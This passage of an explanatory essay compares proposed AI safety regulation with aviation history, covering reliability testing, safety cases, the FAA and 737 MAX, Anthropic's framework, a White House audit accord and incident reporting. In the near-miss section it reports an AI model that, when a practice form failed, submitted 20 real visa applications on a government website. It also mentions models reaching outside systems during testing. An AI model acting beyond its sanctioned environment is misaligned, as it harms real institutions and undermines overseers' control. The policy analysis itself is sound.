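If the model fails once during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 million. The same calculation for the aviation standard of one in a billion gives three billion hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about life-critical software in 1993.

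AI testers have an advantage over test pilots, because computers can run millions of short conversations quickly and nobody dies if one goes wrong. But somebody has to judge the answers, and at a minute each, three million answers would take an expert 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automated judge would be much faster, but testers would have to show that it almost never misses a dangerous answer.

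The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when some users are looking for jailbreaks. Even one failure in a million may be too many in a heavily used service. That rate may be tolerable if the failure is an unwise answer, but not if it is an agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

### Safety cases

The British institute later adopted the safety case, the kind of structured argument that Marcus wanted AI developers to submit for review. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, and in high-risk industries the company running the system normally has to produce it. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

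In August 2024, Geoffrey Irving announced that the institute would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, concentrating on loss of control. That autumn, researchers from the institute and elsewhere published a template for a simpler argument, that a model is not capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks that the attacker would have to complete, and tests whether the model can do them. A critic can then dispute a specific step, for example by arguing that the list omits a kind of attack or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

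This argument fails once models can finish such tasks, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the institute's simulated attacks. The developer would then have to argue that the model's safeguards will hold, which is much harder to show.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished its safety case the previous year, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. AI companies are under commercial pressure to make the same assumption about a model they want to sell. A safety case therefore needs a sceptical reader. The British institute is well placed to be one, though it has no power to demand a safety case from anybody.

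### An industry that asked for rules

American aviation regulation began partly because the industry wanted it. In the early 1920s anyone could build an aircraft and sell rides in it, and crashes were common. Manufacturers and airlines believed flying would not become a large business until the public trusted it, so they supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The act put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The department issued its first type certificate, for a three-seat biplane, in March 1927.

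Aviation is a more encouraging precedent than drug law, which Congress strengthened only after mass poisonings and birth defects. It suggests that a government can create a safety regulator before a major disaster if companies expect to profit from public trust. But AI companies have less reason to want strict rules. Travellers who hear about a crash may stay at home, so one airline's accident can cost every airline money. Someone who uses a chatbot to write code isn't directly harmed if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, and so has less reason to stop using it.

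At first, the Commerce Department had a conflict of interest because it investigated crashes and also ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by. After a 1935 airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department's investigators largely blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress created a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents, but the government abolished it two years later and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules.

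On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. Congress paid for more radar and controllers, and after two collisions between military jets and airliners in 1958, it created the Federal Aviation Agency to manage civil and military air traffic together. In 1967 the agency became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the new Department of Transportation, and Congress established the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate accidents. The NTSB relied on the department for administrative support until 1975, when it became fully independent.

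The industry's support produced basic rules early, but adequate air traffic control came only after 128 people died, and a fully independent investigator took almost half a century. Congress had also given the FAA the job of promoting aviation, and did not remove it until 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, but they have a conflict of interest because the manufacturer pays their salaries.

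Boeing gave its 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds, so it classified a malfunction as less than catastrophic, which allowed it to rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

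The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. Congress tightened the FAA's control over such employees later that year.

Besides the problem of delegation, the FAA was slow to act. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying. It grounded them only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. A regulator with good information and full legal power can still hesitate to act against an important national company.

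An AI regulator would be under greater pressure to delegate than the FAA. The FAA's certification service has more than a thousand staff, many times more than CAISI. AI companies already run most of the tests on their own models, and they employ many of the people who understand the results. A law that let them certify their own models on the government's behalf would give them the same conflict of interest Boeing had, in an industry with far less experience of certification.

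### Anthropic's version of the FAA

Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside Amodei's essay. The framework would apply to companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

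Each company would test its models for these risks, publish the results, and issue a report on its overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, the company would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would examine the company's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report, and publish a review of the report.

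A government agency could act if a company failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the company or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each penalty or forbidding it by law from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

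Anthropic's framework resembles the FAA less than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a type certificate. Under the framework, a company could release a model unless the agency stepped in, which is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. Amodei also called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, but under the framework the company runs the main tests and the evaluator reviews them. A good evaluator with access to the models could run its own tests, but a hurried one might do little more than read the company's report.

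Anthropic's framework has no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion target. It lets the company and the evaluator decide what counts as a significant risk, which is probably unavoidable because nobody could measure whether a model had met a numerical target. But unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI company under this law would not know what it had to demonstrate, beyond persuading its evaluator that the risk was acceptably low.

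The thresholds also differ from aviation's. Even a small manufacturer needs a certificate to sell a new type of airliner, because the rules apply whatever the company's revenue. Anthropic's framework would exempt a small AI company even if its model were dangerous. The framework acknowledges that training dangerous models may come to require less computing power, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

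Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter measures.

### Self-interest and immature tests

Anthropic would be subject to the law it proposed and could benefit from it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The financial thresholds partly answer the first accusation, since they exempt most start-ups. But a growing company would have to pay for evaluators and reports just as it began to compete with the leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls similar requirements in a rival plan from OpenAI a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier.

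Aircraft manufacturers also benefited from the 1926 act, and it made passengers safer, so a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong. Anthropic soon had reason to regret official power over releases, because the June export controls lacked the published standards and protection from arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for. His proposal is easier to defend as a replacement for that kind of intervention than as new regulation of a free market.

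A more serious objection is that the tests are not ready. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist, and that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control. She had not yet published her analysis of Anthropic's framework, but much of the objection applies there too, and Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The safety institutes' tests also have validity problems, which would matter even more if a court were relying on the results.

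Anthropic proposes starting with reviews of companies' own assessments, funding more evaluators, and strengthening the rules as methods improve. Aviation regulation developed in a similar way. The inspectors of 1927 could not have certified a jet airliner, and their successors learned how from decades of flying. But they learned much of it from crashes that each killed a limited number of people, and AI regulators cannot assume that the deaths from a biological weapon would be similarly limited.

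OpenAI's plan is a different compromise. It would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, companies could therefore release models without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could assess them itself, which might be quicker and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

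### An auditor by 31 December

The White House chose voluntary audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. An independent board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

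The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026, according to the White House announcement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore hire its auditor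 a month before its minimum standards are in place.

| | Aircraft type certification | Anthropic's framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of new aircraft types | Large developers above set thresholds | Six companies that signed |
| Who checks the evidence | The FAA, or company staff it authorises | An independent evaluator, then an agency | An auditor the company hires |
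| Position before the check is complete | The aircraft cannot enter service | The company may release the model | The company may release the model |
| Possible result of a bad finding | No certificate | Fines, a ban on new releases, limits on existing models | The board committee ensures a remedy |

The accord goes further than an ordinary model test because auditors are supposed to examine a company's controls during training as well as after release. They could find weaknesses that would never appear in a finished model's test scores. This scope fits the incidents of 2026, when models reached outside systems while their developers were still testing them.

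The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to information the company does not publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends that the leading developers aim for the second level soon, and considers the top two not yet feasible. The White House's December deadlines set no minimum level of access.

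Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would make people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want other ways of paying for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. Their model for overseeing auditors is American accounting, where Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies after the energy company Enron collapsed despite years of approved accounts. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, has neither kind of protection.

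An AI audit can go out of date much faster than an aircraft certificate. An airliner's design changes slowly, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit could become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and software. They recommend continuous automated monitoring, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

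### Near misses and investigators

Certification cannot prevent every accident, so aviation also relies on learning from mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

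The government responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

AI developers have plenty of near misses to report. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode.

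The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, was to design the process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". NASA takes almost the opposite approach, because pilots report more when they fear punishment less. The military also buys AI from these companies, so it is a less neutral recipient of reports than NASA.

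Mandatory systems have their own gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research organisation GovAI, finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. Californian officials concluded that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation. Anthropic's proposal would probably have missed the breach too, because its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or injury. An aviation reporting rule with the same limit would have excluded the United crew's narrow escape.

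An AI version of the NTSB could fill the other gap. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent future accidents, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, since they know the aircraft, but excludes them from the analysis. Because the NTSB does not certify aircraft, it can criticise the FAA's certification decisions without criticising its own work.

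In 2022, the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a computer security body modeled partly on the NTSB. The board concluded in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into officials' email. But it had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

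AI safety institutes have some of the independence an investigator needs because they do not approve models and so have no approvals to defend when something goes wrong. Critics often treat this lack of regulatory power as a weakness. To investigate, an institute would still need a legal right of access to companies' records and staff, as the NTSB has. Aviation history provides a good argument for granting that right, but governments have rarely made this argument.

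Even a well-established investigator can struggle to get results. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA's data already included more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there over about three years. The NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, which the FAA is free to reject. The German trade site airliners.de reported that the NTSB considered the FAA's response inadequate (*NTSB stuft FAA-Reaktion auf Sicherheitsempfehlungen nach Reagan-Kollision als unzureichend ein*).

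Investigations can also take years. Half of international air accident investigations have no final report, according to *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026). An AI company might replace a model several times before an investigation of that length ended. But if the company has kept the model and its records, AI investigators could run it again thousands of times to see how often it makes the same mistake, which crash investigators cannot do with an accident.
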